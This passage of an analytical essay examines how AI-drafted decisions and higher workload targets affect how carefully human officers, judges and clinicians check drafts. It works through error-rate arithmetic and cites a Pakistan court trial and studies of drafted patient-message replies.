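If the office keeps its old target, the officer has more than twice as long to read each file. If it doubles the target, she has the same 12 minutes as before. Even then she may check less, because writing a decision used to force her to find the evidence for it. For example, she had to look for a bank statement before writing that the claimant's savings exceeded the limit, but she can approve a draft that says so without looking for one. If the office triples the target, she has less time to read each file than she needed when she wrote everything herself.

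A higher target also increases the number of drafts she checks. Suppose 5% of drafts are wrong under both targets, and she catches 80% of the faulty ones under the old target but 40% under the tripled one. In the time she used to take for 1,000 files, she now gets through 3,000, and the number of errors issued rises from 10 to 90. Volume alone would have raised it to 30, and the rest of the increase comes from weaker checking. The office also gives 2,000 more people a decision in that time, which matters if they have been waiting for months.

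A trial in Pakistan provides some evidence that judges use time saved by an AI assistant to resolve more cases. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups: one received the assistant and training in its use, one received the assistant and only general training on technology and law, and one received only the general training. The judges mostly used the assistant for legal research and help with drafting, so it did not usually present them with a finished ruling. In a district where about a fifth of judges had the assistant and the specific training, courts resolved an estimated 6.3% more cases in a year. Judges with the assistant did not report more hours of legal research and writing or a heavier workload.

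If all the extra cases came from the one in five judges who had the assistant, those judges would have resolved nearly a third more cases than before. Judges reported deciding 115 cases a month and spending about 16 hours a week on research and writing, or roughly 37 minutes per case. A third more cases in the same hours would cut that to about 28 minutes. Such a large gain from a chatbot is surprising. Part of it may reflect other changes in those districts, since the court records cover districts rather than individual judges.

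Spending less time on each case does no harm if the assistant does the work that the judge used to do in that time. Appeals did not become more common, and Mehmood and colleagues found no decline in the quality of the written opinions they collected. They could not yet examine how often higher courts overturned the rulings, because appeals in Pakistan can take years. They also estimated that the assistant saved the courts about $38 for every dollar spent, based on the salaries of the extra judges the courts would otherwise have needed. Under that method, an hour that a judge spends checking a draft more carefully does not count as a saving. An official who has to justify a tool's cost this way therefore has a reason to raise the target.

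Drafted replies do not always save time. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study of drafts in a hospital's real inbox, found that clinicians who used them spent less time writing but more time reading before they acted, so their total inbox time stayed about the same. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 healthcare workers in New York used only 19% of the drafts. The software also drafted replies to the many messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read. If a hospital had raised its message target in advance because it expected faster replies, staff would have had to spend less time reading to handle the extra messages.

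Before changing a target, an office could measure how the change would affect checking. It could plant a few drafts with known errors among the real ones, as Biro and colleagues did, and compare how many its officers catch at 14 files a day and at 28. The office would have to intercept the planted drafts before they reached a claimant, and tell the officers that it was testing the target, not them.
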